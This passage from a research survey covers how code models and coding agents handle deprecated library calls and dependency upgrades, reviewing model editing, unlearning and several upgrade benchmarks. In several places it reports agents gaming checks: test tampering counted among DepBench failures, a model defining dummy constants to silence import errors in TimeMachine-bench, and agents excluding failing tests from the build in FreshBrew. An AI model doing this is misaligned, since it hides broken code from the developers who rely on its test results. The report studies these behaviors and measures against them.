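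More recently, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) used the same 145 pairs in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* and collected 65,596 functions in which programmers had used the new call. They cut each function off just before that call and had three models complete it five times. The counts in their data imply that the models wrote the deprecated call at least once in roughly 6% to 9% of the functions. This isn't comparable with the 37.4%, because that figure is a share of predicted calls, not functions, and because people who already used the new version wrote the surrounding code.

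The three models are small, with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and their training data ends between February 2023 and February 2024. Coding agents in 2026 run on far more capable models.

A completion model has to rely on its training to choose the current call, but an agent that has just run the program may have a warning in its context that names the replacement. The agent still has to determine how the two calls differ and which behavior this program depends on.

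### Correcting the model by editing it

Model editing is one way to stop a model from writing deprecated calls. It changes a few of the model's parameters to replace one piece of knowledge without retraining it from scratch. Lin and colleagues tried ten editing methods on three small code models. For each model, they kept only the prompts on which it wrote the deprecated call in all three attempts, which left between 905 and 1,401 prompts.

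AdaLoRA was the most effective of the ten. It leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, placing more of them in the parts of the model that matter most for the task. After editing, the models wrote the new call for at least 98% of the prompts used in the edit, but they also changed their answers to unrelated prompts about half the time.

Lin and colleagues suspected that AdaLoRA was overwriting general knowledge, and designed a variant called AdaLoRA-L to avoid this. A language model consists of layers that process text one after another. For each layer *i*, they calculated an importance score,

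*Sᵢ = (1/n) Σⱼ (∂L/∂wᵢⱼ)²*

Here *L* measures how badly the model predicts the name of the new call, *wᵢⱼ* is one of the layer's *n* editable parameters, and the derivative shows how much a small change to that parameter would affect the prediction. Some layers score highly for every call. AdaLoRA-L freezes these, on the assumption that they hold general knowledge, and edits the layers that score highly only for the call in question. In two of the models, the researchers froze eight layers and edited eight others. In CodeGemma, which has only 18 layers, they froze four and edited four.

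They compared both methods with ReplaceAPI, an earlier technique by Wang and colleagues that doesn't alter the model. ReplaceAPI finds deprecated names in the model's output, replaces them with the new ones, and has the model rewrite the rest of the code.

| Method | New call, prompts used in the edit | New call, different code | Same call as before, unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaLoRA | 98–99% | 58–74% | 49–55% |
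| AdaLoRA-L | 98–99% | 74–84% | 80–88% |
| ReplaceAPI | 98% | 97–98% | 86–99% |

By these measures the simple swap does best. Lin and colleagues argue that AdaLoRA-L has the advantage of getting the call's arguments right as well as its name. On the prompts it was trained on, AdaLoRA-L's whole line matched the programmer's original in 64% to 92% of cases, against 13% to 23% for ReplaceAPI. On different code that needed the same call, it matched in only 10% to 21% of cases, slightly less often than ReplaceAPI. A line that doesn't match can still be correct, but these results give little reason to think that the edited models had learned how the new calls work.

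### Making the model forget

Liu and colleagues object to the aim of model editing because a piece of code can often be continued in several good ways, and training a model to write one particular replacement may make it less likely to use the others. In their example, a model made five attempts at a function that checks whether an object has reached its goal. It used the deprecated `torch.norm` once, used the official replacement once, and solved the problem with different functions the other three times.

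Liu and colleagues instead propose unlearning, which lowers the probability of the old call without prescribing a new one. They compared eight methods and preferred Gradient Difference, which trains the model in reverse on completions that contain the deprecated call, making them less likely, while training it normally on other completions the model had produced for the same code, to keep those likely. They also reran AdaLoRA-L for comparison.

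The table below gives averages over the three models. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, and its tests run the model's code.

| Method | Deprecated call | Recommended replacement | HumanEval problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 30.7% | 16.4% | 47.0% |
| Gradient Difference | 3.8% | 23.3% | 46.8% |
| Random labels | 0.2% | 0.1% | 6.3% |
| AdaLoRA-L | 0.6% | 68.0% | 3.9% |

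(The 30.7% isn't a general error rate, because the researchers kept only code for which the model had written the deprecated call at least once.)

The random-label method trains the model to answer these prompts with unrelated text. It almost eliminated deprecated calls, but mainly by ruining the model. For the function that checks an object's position, four of the model's five completions were empty. Empty completions contain no deprecated calls, so this method would rank first if deprecated calls were the only measure.

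Gradient Difference did much less damage, but it didn't remove all the deprecated calls. On code they hadn't been trained on, the models still used deprecated SciPy calls in 14% to 21% of completions, compared with at most 2.4% for TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. The method also worked less well on functions deprecated after the model's original training data ended. In the StarCoder2 model, the deprecated call remained in 16% of completions for these functions and 3.5% for the rest. Only three functions in that comparison were recent deprecations, so the exact numbers aren't reliable, but the direction makes sense because the model had only seen those functions as correct code. Recent deprecations are also the ones an agent is most likely to encounter in a new upgrade.

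The two studies disagree about AdaLoRA-L. Lin and colleagues found that it left HumanEval scores almost unchanged, while Liu and colleagues measured an average drop of 90% relative to the original models. The number of edits is the more likely explanation, since Liu and colleagues attribute the damage to repeated editing on a large scale. Unfamiliarity with the method probably isn't the cause, because three researchers worked on both papers. The test conditions apparently differed too, since the unedited DeepSeek-Coder solved 30% of the problems in the first study and 57% in the second. Until someone explains the disagreement, it would be unwise to assume that a model can be edited for a whole library without side effects.

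### The right name or the right behavior?

Neither correction study tests whether a program still does the same thing after the replacement. Lin and colleagues check a single line for the new name, or compare the text with what a programmer wrote. Liu and colleagues count names and measure how similar the text is. Both teams acknowledge that they don't check functional correctness, because each of several thousand code fragments would need its own test. HumanEval does run code, but its problems are unrelated to the deprecated calls.

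One of Lin and colleagues' own examples shows what a check for names can miss. `torch.svd` and its replacement `torch.linalg.svd`, from the machine-learning library PyTorch, both split a matrix into three parts:

```python
U, S, V = torch.svd(A)
U, S, V = torch.linalg.svd(A)
```

`torch.linalg.svd` returns the last part transposed, with its rows and columns swapped (and conjugated, if the numbers are complex). If `A` is a square matrix, the transposed part has the same shape as the original, so the program keeps running but calculates with the wrong values. A fix that preserves the program's behavior has to undo the transpose and any conjugation. A check that only looks for the name `torch.linalg.svd` passes the code whether or not it does this.

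ReplaceAPI produced a similar problem when it swapped the deprecated `torch.eig` for `torch.linalg.eig`. The model then changed the name again, to `torch.linalg.eigvalsh`, which is meant only for symmetric or Hermitian matrices. Lin and colleagues' check did catch this, because the name didn't match the expected one.

He and Xiao ran the old calls release by release, but recorded only whether each call still worked. They didn't run the replacements on the same inputs and compare the results. For `utcnow()`, that comparison would have to cover how the program later uses the value, because `utcnow()` and its replacement give the same clock time and differ only when the program prints, compares or converts it.

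## How often do agents complete dependency upgrades that change behavior?

Several research teams have told coding agents to upgrade a library or the language in a whole project, then tested whether the program still worked, because counting function names can't show that.

In *Update from Hell*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) ran ten combinations of model and harness on the same 203 real library upgrades. The best combination completed 100 of them (49.3%). On the 156 upgrades where the tests directly check how the new library version behaves, it completed 66 (42.3%).

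These scores are dated. The study first appeared in August 2026 and tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The researchers used newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, to label the failures, but reported no upgrade scores for those models. The best agents at the end of 2026 probably do better, but nobody has published how much better.

The study is also only indirect evidence about warnings, because Luo and colleagues didn't record whether a compiler or library warned about any of the changes. They measured how well agents adapt a project to a changed library, which is the harder part of responding to a warning.

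### From bot updates to test tasks

The benchmark, DepBench, is built on pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can review and merge. Bots such as Dependabot and Renovate open one automatically when a library has a new version. The bot normally edits only the manifest, which lists the libraries a project uses, and the lockfile, which records their exact versions. If the new version breaks the project, a person has to edit the pull request before merging it. The researchers searched GitHub for merged bot pull requests with substantial human edits to the code or tests, and found 4,660.

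A pull request like this can also contain unrelated work. When Luo and colleagues audited the upgrade tasks in an earlier benchmark, BeyondSWE, they found one that actually fixed how a project scores multiple-choice answers. To avoid this, they split each pull request into a manifest patch, a repair patch with the developer's code changes, and a test patch with any changes to tests and their sample data.

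One of the simpler examples is js-wacz, a JavaScript project that moved from version 8 to version 10 of `glob`, a library for finding files by name. The manifest patch changes the version number. The repair patch replaces `glob.sync(path)` with `globSync(path)` and imports the new name. The test patch makes the same replacement in a test that counts files.

The researchers then checked that the three patches depended on each other. Write *b* for the project before the upgrade, *m* for the manifest patch, *c* for the repair patch and *t* for the test patch. The symbol ⊕ means "with this patch applied", and *Ω* is the result of installing, building and testing the project. A pull request could become a task only if all of these held:

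*Ω(b) = pass*

*Ω(b ⊕ m ⊕ t) = fail*

*Ω(b ⊕ m ⊕ c ⊕ t) = pass*

*Ω(b ⊕ c ⊕ t) = fail*

The project worked before the upgrade. With the new library and the new tests but no repair, it fails. The developer's repair makes it pass, but the same repair fails if the old library is still installed. This last condition stops an agent from passing without doing the upgrade. In js-wacz, for instance, the repair fails with the old version 8 of `glob` because that version has no `globSync` to import.

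Of the 4,660 candidates, 203 became tasks: 68 in JavaScript (npm and yarn), 65 in Java, 40 in Go, 20 in Rust and 10 in Python.

The validation rule doesn't include a fifth run that would have been useful, with the new library and the project's original tests, *Ω(b ⊕ m)*. If those tests still pass, the change is silent, because nothing in the project reveals it to the agent. A "fail" in the rule can be a compiler error, a crash or a failed test, so the 203 tasks mix silent changes with others that stop the build at once. Luo and colleagues don't say how many there are of each.

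Each agent received the project in its old state and an instruction to upgrade, with all instructions written from the same template. It had an hour and could download libraries and read their documentation. It couldn't see the developer's repair or the test patch, and the harness blocked the project's own pages on GitHub. Afterwards the researchers applied the test patch and ran the tests. Tests that the agent can't see while it works are called held-out tests.

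### Results by model and harness

| Tasks passed, of 203 | Claude Code | Codex | Copilot CLI | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 70 | 99 | 100 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84 | not run | 88 | 79 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57 | not run | 57 | 53 |

Each combination had one attempt at each task. The 95% confidence interval for the best score runs from about 42% to 56%, so Copilot CLI's one-task lead over Codex is not evidence that it performs better.

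The gap between GPT-5.5's results in Copilot CLI and Claude Code is too large to be chance. Part of the reason may be a poor fit between OpenAI's model and Claude Code, which Anthropic makes. Claude Code did almost as well as Copilot CLI when both ran Claude Opus 4.8. The harness can also fail in ways that have little to do with understanding code. Among GPT-5.5's failures in OpenCode, 36 involved running out of time and 24 involved no effective upgrade, compared with 10 and 1 in Copilot CLI. A model's score of 40% in one harness is therefore weak evidence about what it could do in another.

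All ten combinations failed on 65 tasks, and at least one combination passed each of the other 138. Rust was among the harder ecosystems, and no combination passed more than 9 of its 20 tasks. These were upgrades of Rust libraries, and Luo and colleagues don't mention any change of edition. The best result in Java was much higher, at 40 of the 65 Java tasks.

### Do agents do worse when behavior changes?

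Luo and colleagues sorted the test patches by what they change. The last column below shows how many tasks GPT-5.5 failed in all four harnesses.

| What the test patch changes | Tasks | Failed in all four harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects existing expectations only | 87 | 36 (41%) |
| Combines several kinds of change to tests | 55 | 29 (53%) |
| Adds new tests only | 14 | 4 (29%) |
| Changes sample data or test setup only | 47 | 8 (17%) |

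The first three rows cover the 156 tasks whose tests directly check the library's behavior. Copilot CLI with GPT-5.5 passed 42% of these and 72% (34) of the other 47. So agents did worse on upgrades where the tests check a change in behavior.

This may partly reflect the size of the tasks. The test patch changed an average of 76 lines across four files for tasks that GPT-5.5 failed in every harness, and 37 lines across two files for tasks it passed in every harness. "Behavior" is also a broad term here. In one task, a new version of OpenAI's programming library changes how a program creates a client and requests a chat reply, so a program that calls the old interface would normally break with an error. The tests check this change through a stand-in for the client, and code that only updates the import fails.

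The create-typescript-app task is closer to a silent change. The project generates starter files for other projects, and the upgrade moves it from version 8 to version 9 of the package manager pnpm. The held-out test checks that the generated files specify version 9. An agent could easily update the project's own copy of pnpm but leave the generator writing the old version number, and the generator would still run without errors or warnings.

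An agent can learn about changes like this from release notes. By an automated count, Copilot CLI with GPT-5.5 consulted documentation, release notes or a migration guide in only 18 of its 203 runs. It inspected the library's code or interface in 151 runs and ran a build or tests in 169. Codex with the same model consulted documentation in 97 runs and passed one task fewer, so reading documentation made no obvious difference to the number of tasks passed, though it ought to matter more for silent changes.

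### Why 1,262 runs failed

The ten combinations produced 2,030 runs, of which 1,262 failed. Two language models, Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each labeled every failed run using its record, the agent's patch, the developer's patch and the test results. A run could have several labels, and GPT-6 Astra settled disagreements between the two models.

| Label | Meaning | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete migration | The agent attempted the upgrade but left omissions or inconsistencies | 460 (36.5%) |
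| Wrong semantic output | The adapted code runs but behaves incorrectly | 397 (31.5%) |
| Wrong root cause | The agent based its repair on a mistaken diagnosis | 361 (28.6%) |
| Install or build failure | Libraries or build tools failed, apart from compiler errors in the project's code | 215 (17.0%) |
| Timeout | The run exceeded its time limit | 187 (14.8%) |
| No upgrade attempted | The old library stayed, or the agent made no effective upgrade | 154 (12.2%) |
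| Runtime exception | The harness, a service or the environment failed | 74 (5.9%) |
| Test tampering | The agent weakened or bypassed a test in a way that mattered | 71 (5.6%) |

The two models agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the models may share biases, which a third model wouldn't correct. The order of the top three labels could easily change with human annotators, but all three are common enough that they are unlikely to be artifacts.

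"Wrong semantic output" is the failure label closest to this report's subject, and it applies to almost 20% of all runs when successful runs are counted in the total. It was also the most frequent label in each of the three best combinations: 44 of 103 failures for Copilot CLI with GPT-5.5, 41 of 104 for Codex, and 57 of 115 for Copilot CLI with Claude Opus 4.8. Gemini 3.5 Flash in Copilot CLI received it for only 22 of 146 failures, but had 78 incomplete migrations. Weaker agents may fail before they produce a program that runs and does the wrong thing. If so, as models improve, a larger share of the remaining failures will be wrong semantic output, which is the hardest kind to notice.

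Test tampering was rare, at 3.5% of all runs. This figure counts tampering only in failed runs, so it excludes any agent that weakened a test and passed. Agents also had little incentive to tamper, because the researchers applied their own test patch before grading.

### A changed meaning: overflow in Gremlin

ArcadeDB is a database that supports Gremlin, a language for querying networks of connected items. It gets Gremlin from the Apache TinkerPop library, which one DepBench task upgrades from version 3.7.4 to 3.8.0.

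The change affects numbers that grow too large for their type. Java's `long` type holds whole numbers up to 9,223,372,036,854,775,807. Adding one to that number in Java wraps around to the lowest possible value, which is negative. An ArcadeDB test ran the same addition as a Gremlin query and expected Java's result. Under version 3.8.0, the query stops with the error "long overflow".

The change is harder to notice with smaller types. If an `int` calculation overflows in version 3.8.0, the library switches to the larger type `long` and continues without an error, giving the program a different number.

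Apache TinkerPop's upgrade guide lists the change among the breaking changes, under "Auto-promotion of Numbers". Greer (2025), in *Apache TinkerPop 3.8.0 Released*, also told users to consult the guide carefully because the release changes the meaning of many query steps.

ArcadeDB's maintainers accepted the new behavior. They changed the test to expect the error and adjusted the project's own code for comparing values to fit the new version. Codex and Copilot CLI, both with GPT-5.5, instead each added or modified a local version of `NumberHelper`, the library's arithmetic class, to restore the old overflow behavior, and both failed the held-out test.

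This is less clearly a semantic error than Luo and colleagues suggest. The agents had evidently noticed the change, since they went to some trouble to reverse it. One of the project's tests required the old result, and the instruction did not specify which behavior the maintainers wanted. By the definitions used earlier, the agents attempted a preserving fix where the owner wanted an adopting one.

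There are still good reasons to prefer what the maintainers did. A large positive number that turns negative is almost always a bug, and a project that overrides part of a library has to maintain that override through every later upgrade. An agent that had read the upgrade guide could have inferred that TinkerPop's developers meant to remove the old result, and could at least have reported that it was restoring that result.

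### A type that changed halfway: the GitLab client

In the other case study, agents only partly completed a change. The project, renoglaab, is written in Go and uses a library to communicate with GitLab, a service that hosts code. Between versions 0.161.1 and 1.2.0, the library changed the type of its IDs from `int` to `int64`. Go treats these as different types even on computers where both have 64 bits, so programs must convert between them explicitly.

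Codex and Copilot CLI, again with GPT-5.5, both switched the code that calls the library to `int64`. But they left a helper function that converts the numbers back to `int` and returns a list of those. The held-out test expected a list of `int64`:

```
expected: []int64([]int64(1))
actual  : []int([]int(1))
```

Luo and colleagues present this as a typical incomplete migration, in which an agent fixes the code that uses the library directly but doesn't carry the change through the rest of the project. That is a fair description of the code, but the library's migration guide, which they quote, allows users either to adopt `int64` or to convert the numbers to `int`. The agents converted them. Go's `int` has 64 bits on most current computers, so the program would probably behave the same as the developer's version there. On a 32-bit machine, a very large ID would come out wrong, a problem the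 library's change was partly meant to prevent.

The held-out test failed because an internal function returned a different type from the one the developer had chosen. Some of the 65 unsolved tasks may be unfair in the same way, so 49.3% may understate how often the upgraded program would have worked. The score could also be too high, because a patch can pass while breaking behavior that the tests don't check. It is hard to say which error is larger without inspecting the patches manually.

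### Can written instructions help?

After studying the failures, Luo and colleagues wrote DepUpgrader, a short set of instructions that an agent reads before it starts. It tells the agent to confirm the target version and extract migration rules from documentation for that version or from the installed library. Each rule gives the old call, the new call, the required edit and the evidence for it, and the agent must "not guess replacements". The agent then searches the project for affected code, including wrappers and renamed imports, and makes the smallest consistent set of edits. Finally, it runs the build and tests, searches for leftover uses of the old version and reviews its changes.

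With these instructions, Copilot CLI running GPT-5.5 passed 115 tasks instead of 100, a relative gain of 15.0% (about seven percentage points). Codex with the same model passed 105 instead of 99, a relative gain of 6.1% (about three percentage points).

The smaller gain could easily be noise. The researchers report no significance test for either gain, and they tested the instructions on the same tasks whose failures had led them to write them. The instructions contain no answers to particular tasks, but a new set of upgrades would be a better test.

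In *DepRepair* (July 2026), Yang, Lu and colleagues found some evidence that the form of the instructions matters. Their benchmark is also called DepBench, but it is a separate set of 95 tasks drawn from ten popular libraries. They gave some agents the library's raw changelog or migration guide and gave others only the code and the version numbers. The agents did worse with the raw text. Codex with GPT-5.5 fell from 87.4% to 73.7%, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 81.1% to 57.9%.

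Yang and colleagues' own method has a model condense the documentation into rules that each give an old name, a new name and a required edit, much like the rules in DepUpgrader. It then finds the affected code and asks the model for a patch in a single call. With GPT-5.5, the method passed 89.5% of tasks, compared with 82.1% for a single call without the extra steps. Its result differed from that of Codex working from minimal information by two tasks, which isn't statistically significant.

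Codex's 87.4% here is far higher than its 48.8% on the 203 upgrades, although it couldn't run any code while working on the 95. The 95 were probably easier, because all ten libraries had well-documented major releases and 50 of the upgrades dealt with parts of a library that had been renamed or moved. The published counts are also inconsistent. Yang and colleagues report that Codex passed 83 tasks but returned no patch on 21, so at least nine tasks must have passed without an edit. Their check that the unrepaired code fails should have ruled this out.

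Neither set of rules would help much with a change like the one to Rust's drop order. The old and new code are identical, so there is no old name to search for. An agent would have to read about the new behavior in the documentation and then look for code whose results depend on it. DepUpgrader tells agents to adapt the code for "behavior or lifecycle changes", but gives no method for finding the affected code.

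### What other benchmarks count as a success

Most other upgrade benchmarks test whether the project builds and its old tests pass. This weaker standard can miss failures. Spotify reported in September 2026 that an automated upgrade had passed its safety checks and then failed after deployment.

Fujii, Morishita and colleagues (2026) built the upgrade tasks in *TimeMachine-bench* from Python projects whose tests passed with the library versions available when the code was saved but failed with those available on July 31, 2025. Of the projects that passed with the old versions, 36.8% had at least one failure with the new ones. The benchmark excludes the other 63.2%, along with any silent behavior changes in them. For the 100 tasks in the main evaluation, the researchers also excluded problems that were hard to solve without returning to an older library version, such as calculation errors.

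Agents could run the failing tests but not edit them. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, passed 99 of the 100 tasks, but at least one of those passes was not a correct upgrade. `pysnmp`, a library for managing network devices, had moved some constants to another module. The model tried several locations, didn't find the constants, and defined dummy ones to remove the import errors. The tests passed because none of them depended on the values. This workaround replaced a clear error with a silent behavior change, and Fujii and colleagues warn that it could introduce serious bugs in untested code.

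Two benchmarks test agents on upgrading Java projects from Java 8 to Java 17. *FreshBrew* (May, Misra and colleagues, 2025) uses 228 projects whose tests cover at least half of the code. An upgrade succeeds if the project compiles, passes its original tests, and loses no more than five percentage points of test coverage. With the best agent, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash, 79.8% of the projects compiled, 63.2% passed their tests, and 52.3% also met the coverage limit.

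The coverage limit is meant to catch agents that remove whatever fails. In one project, Gemini 2.5 Flash dealt with two failing tests by excluding them from the build. In another, o3-mini fixed every compiler error but missed that a central component could no longer start. The program caught the error and only logged it, so the test passed, but coverage fell because part of the business logic never ran.

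This check is useful, but it measures only which lines ran, so a line that produces a different number after the upgrade still counts as covered. May and colleagues also found, in a sample of 50 attempts, that many cheating agents stayed below the five-point limit.

*MigrationBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the other Java benchmark, relies on the old tests and checks that agents don't remove or rename any. In results added to a 2026 version, an agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on 71.67% of 300 difficult projects. When the researchers only required the main code to compile, the figure rose to 97.67%, so 78 projects compiled but failed the stricter check. The median project has between eight and nine tests, so even the stricter check is limited for some projects.

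The same agent's pass rate was only 15.33% when the task also required the latest major versions of common libraries. Telling the agent about this requirement raised the rate to 45.67%, and giving it a way to look up version numbers raised it to 53.33%. Library upgrades were therefore harder than the language upgrade alone, but part of the initial gap arose because the agent hadn't been told to upgrade the libraries.

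*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests long-term maintenance instead. Agents developed a Python project over as many as 20 rounds, and the researchers recorded whether they broke any test that had passed before. In March 2026, most of the 20 models avoided breaking tests in fewer than a quarter of the projects, and only two models, both Claude Opus, avoided it in more than half. The benchmark therefore measures whether agents preserve behavior that tests cover. But it includes no dependency upgrades, because the researchers deliberately chose stretches of each project's history in which the libraries stayed the same.

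In *LLM Agents for Automated Dependency Upgrades*, Tawosi, Alamir and colleagues at J.P. Morgan (2025) compared agents' upgrades with a human's, though only as text. Their agents, built on GPT-4o, keep editing until a project builds and its tests pass. The tests might not be comprehensive and didn't cover deployment settings, so the researchers compared the agents' edits to three artificial Java projects line by line with a manual upgrade. The paper's summary gives a precision of 71.4%, which is the share of the agents' line edits that the person also made, not the share of upgrades that succeeded. In one upgrade, the agents removed seven lines, five of which (71.4%) the person had also removed, but the person had removed 37 lines in total.

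Two other studies from 2026 used newer models or longer tasks. *Agentic Generation of AST Transformation Rules for Fixing Breaking Updates*, from June, had agents write reusable rules for repairing Java code instead of editing it directly. With Gemini 3.1 Pro and the simpler of two rule-writing tools, 66 of 84 well-formed rules led to a successful build, and none of the failures were test failures. In *SWE-Chain*, agents write the library changes themselves, developing successive releases of Python packages that each start from the agent's previous version.

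None of these benchmarks is limited to changes that leave a library's interface intact. BBCBench, which *Who Broke Me?* (2026) introduced in October, is.

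## Can agents find the cause of a behavior change, and do better messages help?

BBCBench contains 100 library upgrades, 41 in Python and 59 in JavaScript, that broke a real project without changing the library's interface. After each upgrade, at least one test fails, which signals to the agent that something is wrong, but no compiler error points to the library. *Who Broke Me?*, the BBCBench paper, is by the same four researchers as the literature review by Chen and colleagues.

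Agents using two inexpensive models repaired 49.7% and 60.0% of the cases when given only the broken project and its error output. In most failed runs, the agent never found which part of the library had changed.

### The `sample()` function in lodash

One of the projects, hubot-coffeepoll, is a chat-bot plugin for voting on coffee shops. It uses lodash, a popular JavaScript library of helper functions, to pick three random candidates. The upgrade moves lodash from version 3.10.1 to 4.17.21.

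```javascript
_.sample(venues, 3)      // version 3: an array of three random venues
_.sample(venues, 3)      // version 4: one venue, because the 3 has no effect
_.sampleSize(venues, 3)  // version 4: an array of three random venues
```

JavaScript doesn't check how many arguments a call passes, so the old call still runs. But the plugin now receives a single object where it expects an array, stores an empty list of venues, and fails six tests. The error output names only the test file and doesn't mention lodash.

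An agent with no further information kept editing `pickWinner`, the function the failing tests pointed to, until it ran out of steps. It never edited the call to `_.sample()`, the only line that needed to change.

### How the researchers chose and graded the cases

Eleven cases came from TimeMachine-bench, and 29 came from commits where maintainers adapted their project to a new library version. For the other 60, the researchers started with a behavior change described in a library's documentation, found a project that used the changed function, and applied the documented fix themselves.

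They read every fix to decide whether the change was behavioral. They counted a fix that explicitly set an old default, but not one that only renamed a function. A test also had to fail because the new behavior led to a wrong value or a runtime error. They dropped cases where the error output pointed to the right line and a mechanical edit there was enough to fix the problem.

This last rule makes BBCBench harder than a random sample of behavioral breaks, so its pass rates don't measure how often agents handle such breaks in general. The benchmark is too easy in another way, because it excludes changes that no test detects.

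An agent may edit the project's tests while it works, but the grading script discards those edits because an agent could otherwise pass by weakening a test. The script keeps the agent's changes to the program, adds the test changes from the reference fix, and runs all the tests with the new library installed. The old tests need changing because some of them check for behavior that the library's maintainers changed on purpose, so a correct repair would fail them. The agent never sees the new tests, so it has to work out whether the project should keep the old behavior or adopt the new one.

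### Where the unaided agents went wrong

The researchers ran two open models, qwen3-coder and GLM-4.5-Air, in mini-swe-agent, a harness that gives the model a command line and little else. Each model attempted all 100 cases three times, with a limit of 100 steps, 30 minutes and $4 per run. The researchers chose low-priced models because a single library release can break many projects, and each project needs its own repair. They did not test the much stronger models available by then.

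In 61.3% of qwen3-coder's runs and 83.0% of GLM-4.5-Air's, the agent read neither the upgraded library's documentation nor its code. It relied on the error output and on trying things out. No qwen3-coder run compared the source code or tests of the two library versions.

Stronger agents may be more likely to inspect the library. On the 203-task DepBench, Copilot CLI with GPT-5.5 usually inspected it. However, the two studies counted inspections differently, and the DepBench agents had more reason to look because they had to carry out the upgrade themselves.

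A language model then labeled each failed run, and two of the researchers checked every label. In 66.9% of qwen3-coder's failures and 69.2% of GLM-4.5-Air's, the agent never identified the function or feature responsible. In most of the others, it identified the cause but wrote a wrong fix.

Agents passed much more often when they identified the cause. qwen3-coder passed 66.7% of the runs in which it identified the cause and 32.7% of the rest, and GLM-4.5-Air passed 75.8% and 43.5%. Part of this gap is presumably because some cases are easier both to diagnose and to repair.

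More worryingly, about a third of the successful runs never identified the cause. Some of these agents may have patched the symptom, for example by converting an unexpected value just before the line that failed. This can be correct, but the problem remains if the project also uses the changed function in code that no test covers. The researchers describe their pass rates as an upper bound on correct repairs because the tests don't cover every behavior.

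### Comparing library calls under both versions

Differential execution means running the same program or test under two versions and comparing what happens. Other researchers had already used it to detect incompatibilities. *Who Broke Me?* uses it in a tool called BBCFixer to look for the likely cause of an incompatibility before the agent starts work.

BBCFixer runs the failing test with the old library and again with the new one. Each time, it records every call that enters the library from outside, along with the arguments and the return value. It then matches the calls from the two runs and picks out those whose return values differ.

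Several calls may return different results in the old and new versions. In the researchers' example, a test calls `format_date`, which returns `2026-08-11` in the old version and `11/08/2026` in the new one. The test then calls `render`, whose output also differs because it contains the date. BBCFixer ranks calls from the project's own code above calls from other libraries, and then ranks calls from files that appear in the error output above the rest. If calls are still tied, it picks the earliest, which in this example is `format_date`, the actual cause.

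The next step uses the library's diff, which lists all the lines that changed between the two versions. The median diff in BBCBench has 115,866 lines, far too many for an agent to read. BBCFixer keeps only the changed lines that contain the top-ranked function's name or a term from the error output, such as an exception name, plus a few lines around each. If the library's maintainers updated their tests for the new behavior, the filtered diff may include the new expected result.

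The agent's first prompt then contains the top-ranked call, its old and new return values, and the most relevant parts of the diff. The rest is in files the agent can open.

In the coffee-shop case, the agent learned that `_.sample()` returned three elements under the old version and one object under the new version. It identified the function as the cause within five steps and had applied the one-line fix after 26 steps.

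### How much the comparison helped

The table shows average pass rates over the three rounds. BDUpdater is an earlier tool that collects information from a library's documentation.

| What the agent received | qwen3-coder | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|
| Broken project and error output only | 49.7% | 60.0% |
| BDUpdater | 38.0% | 61.7% |
| BBCFixer | 58.0% | 67.3% |
| BBCFixer without the differing call | 53.7% | 61.0% |
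| BBCFixer without the library diff | 51.3% | 62.7% |

BBCFixer outperformed the unaided agent by 8.3 percentage points with qwen3-coder (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 15.3) and by 7.3 points with GLM-4.5-Air (1.3 to 13.7). The gain is probably real, but it could be less than 2 points with either model.

BBCFixer mainly helped with cases that the agents could already repair some of the time. The number of cases repaired in all three runs rose from 33 to 42 for qwen3-coder and from 42 to 56 for GLM-4.5-Air. The number repaired at least once rose less, from 68 to 74 for qwen3-coder and from 75 to 76 for GLM-4.5-Air.

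Removing either the differing call or the library diff lowered the pass rate by 4.3 to 6.7 points. The researchers conclude that the tool needs both. The averages fit that conclusion, but only one of the four differences was statistically significant, and 100 cases are too few to settle whether it needs both.

BBCFixer's evidence pointed to the right cause in only 51 of the 100 cases, where its gain was about 10 points for each model. The published averages imply that even in the other 49 cases, it gained about six points with qwen3-coder and five with GLM-4.5-Air. Some of this gain may come from BBCFixer's instructions for using the evidence, which the unaided agents didn't get. The researchers acknowledge that they measured the effect of the whole procedure and would need identical prompts to isolate the effect of the evidence.

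In 27 of those 49 cases, the recorder missed the relevant call in at least one of the two runs, for instance because a test runner loaded the library in an unusual way. In 11, another call ranked higher than the relevant one. In the remaining 11, the change didn't alter any recorded return value, because it acted through something like an operator, a setting or a callback (a function the program passes to the library to call later).

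Rust's drop order would be a problem of this last type, because it doesn't affect what `measure` returns. BBCFixer also needs a failing test to start from, and a project with such a change may not have one.

### What about the library's documentation?

An agent can also look for the cause in a changelog or migration guide, if the change is documented there. *Who Broke Me?* cites an older study of Java libraries in which only 27.7% of the behavioral incompatibilities had any documentation.

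JavaScript maintainers may do better at recording breaking changes. *Break to Adapt* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined the 1,000 packages that other npm packages depend on most, and found records of breaking changes for 83.8% of them. The records may not cover every change, and they are often vague. Only 56.9% include the name of the affected function or object, and 44.7% include an explanation of how to adapt a program.

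Xia and colleagues give an example from Async, a library for managing tasks that take time to finish. Its `doWhilst` function repeats a task for as long as a test function tells it to continue. Before version 3, the test function simply returned its answer. From version 3 it has to pass the answer to a callback. Old code raises no explicit error after the upgrade, but its logic no longer works. The researchers asked GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, to fix one such test function:

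```javascript
() => q.nextToken                      // the original
(cb) => cb(null, q.nextToken)          // GPT-4.1 with the changelog
(value, cb) => cb(null, q.nextToken)   // GPT-4.1 with detailed records
```

With no information about the change, the model invented a different one and fixed that. With the changelog, it understood the cause but left out a parameter. The library passes a value first and the callback second, so the model's code tries to call the value as a function, and the program stops with an error. The model wrote a correct fix only when it had details from the library's commits and tests.

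BDUpdater, the tool from the same paper, gathers these details automatically. A model extracts each breaking change from the changelog, searches commits, discussions and tests for any missing details, and then adapts the affected code. With GPT-4.1, BDUpdater repaired 76 of 84 projects (90.5%).

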